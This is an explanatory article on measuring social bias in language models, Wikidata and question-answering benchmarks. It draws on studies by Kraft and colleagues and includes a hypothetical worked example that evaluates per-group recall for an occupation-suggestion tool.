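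They also measured factual accuracy by having the models complete sentences based on Wikidata triples, such as "Dante was born in ___". RoBERTa was right for 19.4% of the facts about men and 12.7% of those about women, and CoLAKE for 21.0% and 13.8%. The added knowledge improved accuracy for both groups but widened the gap slightly, from 6.7 points to 7.3. CoLAKE has the best gender scores on every stereotype test but the largest gender gap in accuracy, and one kind of test alone would not have shown both results. The cause of the gap is unclear, because the facts about women may also be harder to guess.

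For the qualitative part, Kraft and Soulier drew on published surveys and studies of Wikipedia and Wikidata editors. In a 2023 survey, 13% of active editors were women and 4% were gender-diverse. Other studies found that editors were more likely to revert women's contributions, and that women and LGBTQIA+ editors faced harassment and death threats. In Germany, the founders of Equalpedia raised public money for a team that would add articles about women and LGBTQIA+ people to Wikipedia. After repeated conflicts over their edits, they built a separate site instead.

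Recruiting more contributors may do little to close the gaps if existing editors drive them away, and counting triples would not reveal that problem. But this evidence does not show that Wikidata's editors caused the accuracy gap in these models, since RoBERTa had nearly the same gap without the added facts.

### Reading papers and counting entities

In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) planned a qualitative and a quantitative study together. They read 30 papers that introduced popular benchmarks for question answering and reading comprehension. Kraft and one of 12 outside annotators independently answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.78). The team then counted the people, places and religions in 20 of the datasets.

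Of the 29 benchmarks that used human annotators, 17 came with no demographic information about the annotators, and no paper gave their age, gender or ethnicity. In the datasets, Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the United States accounted for 56% of the named locations.

The reading helps explain some of the counts. DROP, for example, has a large majority of men, and its passages come from history articles and summaries of American football games, according to its paper. WinoGrande, which its creators checked for gender bias, has one of the most balanced gender ratios. Kraft and colleagues also asked whether the backgrounds of the datasets' creators explained the imbalances, but too few papers reported this information.

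They looked up people's gender and religion in Wikidata, so their counts inherit its gaps. In CommonsenseQA they found only 33 people with a recorded gender, so they also searched the questions for gendered words, a check that doesn't depend on Wikidata. "He", "man" or "his" appeared in 179 questions, and "she", "woman", "her" or "hers" in 49. This agrees with the imbalance among the 33 people, 28 of whom were male.

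### Kraft's position in 2026

In her dissertation, defended in February 2026, Kraft still argues for using several kinds of evidence, but she is more sceptical about measurement. She thinks "more bias" and "less bias" make sense in statistics, but that nobody can quantify bias in the cultural sense of a preference or leaning. On this view, no combination of scores measures how much social bias there is, though the scores can still show whether a tool works for the people it is meant to serve.

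Kraft's example is a chatbot that assists researchers in a Western industrial setting. Its developers should state which users and tasks it is for, test it separately for each, and market it only for those uses. The 2022 survey instead called for predictions based on data about the world as it should be, wording that Kraft now says implied a single correct view of the world. She still wants technology to correct existing inequalities, but would judge each tool by standards that suit its context.

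The newer position is more practical, because a small team can state a purpose but cannot settle how the world should be. It also leaves a loophole, because a company could declare that its tool is not intended for the groups it serves badly. Kraft supports alternatives such as Papa Reo, a project in which Māori people develop their own language technology. Such support would help some of those groups, but it would not oblige the company to improve its tool.

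### A worked example

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. A team wants to use a Wikidata embedding to suggest occupations for people who have none in the graph. The tool will show an editor three suggestions, and the editor can add one after finding a source.

Before training anything, the team writes down two possible harms. The tool might find women's occupations less often than men's, which would widen the gaps in the graph, or it might make demeaning suggestions. To guard against unequal performance, the team requires recall for every group to be no more than 5 percentage points below overall recall.

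The team compares men and women from Western Europe and North America with men and women from elsewhere. Everyone in the test was born between 1940 and 1990, so the groups do not come from different centuries. There are too few non-binary and trans people for detailed scores, so the team reports one combined figure for them and relies more on reviewers.

To measure recall, the team hides the known occupations of 8,000 men and women and counts how often the right one is among the three suggestions. It uses projection scores only to find occupations that need a closer look. It trains the embedding five times, each time from different random vectors:

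| Group | People | Recall in five runs (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, Western Europe and North America | 4,000 | 71, 70, 72, 71, 71 | 71% |
| Women, Western Europe and North America | 1,500 | 69, 70, 68, 69, 69 | 69% |
| Men, elsewhere | 2,000 | 66, 64, 65, 66, 64 | 65% |
| Women, elsewhere | 500 | 55, 51, 54, 52, 53 | 53% |

Overall recall is 68%. Recall for women is 65%, which is within the limit, so the tool would have passed a test by gender alone. It would have narrowly failed a test by region alone, because recall for everyone from elsewhere is 62.6%, but that test would not have shown that the men in that group are within the limit. Recall for women from elsewhere is 15 points below the overall figure. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because retraining changes their recall by at most 4 points and the margin of error for 500 people is also about 4 points.

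To test the effect of recorded gender, the team then switches it for the 8,000 people and retrains, which changes the first suggestion for 15% of them. Retraining from new random vectors without switching gender also changes the first suggestion for 12%. Recorded gender therefore accounts for only about 3 percentage points, though other facts about a person can still reveal their gender.

Next, the team pays 12 reviewers, mostly women from the regions with low recall, along with some trans and non-binary editors. It collects 200 wrong suggestions for women and 200 for men, and three reviewers rate each one. A majority rates 30 of the suggestions for women as demeaning, such as "socialite" for a politician, but only 6 of those for men. Two reviewers notice that the tool often suggests "activist" for lawyers. In some countries, a false public record of activism could endanger a living person.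 The team had not thought of this harm and could not have found it from the recall figures, in which all mistakes count equally.

The tool does not meet the team's limit. Switching it off only for women from elsewhere would leave their entries even emptier, since it finds the right occupation for 53% of them. The team postpones the launch, adds more facts about these women, blocks "activist" and similar suggestions for living people, and plans to repeat the test. Another team might reasonably launch at once, because editors check every suggestion. Either team should expect lower recall in practice, since people whose occupations are already in Wikidata probably have fuller entries than those whose occupations are missing.

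### Cost and comparability

The most obvious objection is the amount of work involved. Kraft and colleagues say that the effort of annotation limited the scope of their study. In a trial workshop, newcomers took a long time to understand the list of codes, so the researchers sped this up by turning the codes into questions with fixed answers.

Most organisations could afford the review in the worked example. It needs 1,200 ratings, which take 60 hours at three minutes each. They would cost about $660 at the rate Mehrabi and colleagues paid, about $11 an hour, although skilled reviewers from several countries would cost more. The ten training runs would take less than seven hours on a graph like the one Du and colleagues used, but much longer on all of Wikidata. To save money, a team could run automatic tests on every version and bring back the reviewers only when the results or the intended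 use changed.

A set of results gives researchers no single number for ranking models, which is another objection to this approach. But a single number can be misleading, as the averages in Kraft and Soulier's study show. In the worked example, an average over all women would have hidden the main problem. People who need a ranking could use recall for the worst-served group, which is 53% in this example, as long as they use the same test for every model.

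Having many measures also makes it easier to pick a flattering one. Kraft and Soulier's three tests give 16 scores for separate traits, and each of the three models comes first on at least three of them, so a developer could advertise any of the models as the least biased. The best protection is to choose the measures and limits before seeing the results, and then publish all the results.

### Whose judgment counts

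Qualitative results depend on who judges. The outside annotators in the benchmark study thought four papers had analysed social bias, but some of those papers had only balanced the answers or examined how much annotators varied. Kraft and colleagues used a narrower definition and mostly reported Kraft's own answers. In her dissertation, Kraft also cites evidence that people's identity and politics affect what they call toxic, and that outsiders can mistake banter or reclaimed slurs for aggression.

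Automatic scores don't avoid this problem, because people choose the seed terms and the threshold, and classifiers often learn from human labels. A study that uses a panel of reviewers can at least report who they were and where they disagreed. Majority vote isn't always a good way to settle those disagreements. If only the two reviewers who know a country's courts see the danger in "activist", a vote would discard the best-informed opinion. A small panel still can't represent everyone affected, and Kraft and Soulier warn against treating inclusion as a complete remedy for injustice.

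### Fairness criteria that conflict

As in the dispute over COMPAS, no evaluation can require every kind of fairness at once. Suppose that 30% of the men and 10% of the women in a test are engineers. A tool finds 70% of the engineers in each group and wrongly suggests "engineer" for 5% of everyone else:

| | Per 1,000 men | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers found | 210 | 70 |
| Wrong "engineer" suggestions | 35 | 45 |
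| Share of suggestions that are correct | 86% | 61% |

The error rates are equal, but the suggestions are less reliable for women, and men receive them about twice as often.

A team can still measure all three and use the stated harm to decide which matters most. If editors check every suggestion against a source, a wrong one does little harm, so equal recall should usually come first. If a bot added the occupations without any check, 39% of the new "engineer" entries for women would be false, compared with 14% of those for men, and equal reliability would matter more.
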